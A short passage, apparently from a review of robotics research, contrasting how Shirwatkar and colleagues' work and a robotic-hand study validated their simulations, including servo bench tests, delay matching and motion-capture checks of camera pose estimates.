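Shirwatkar and colleagues claim no safety guarantee, and the hand's filter has none either. The hand study did the most to test what it relied on. Its researchers measured a servo on a test bench, played the same finger movements on the real and simulated hands to match their delays, and checked the camera's pose estimates against motion capture. The motion capture comparison showed that the simulated camera matched the real one well for two objects and poorly for the other two, a difference that a count of drops alone would not have explained.
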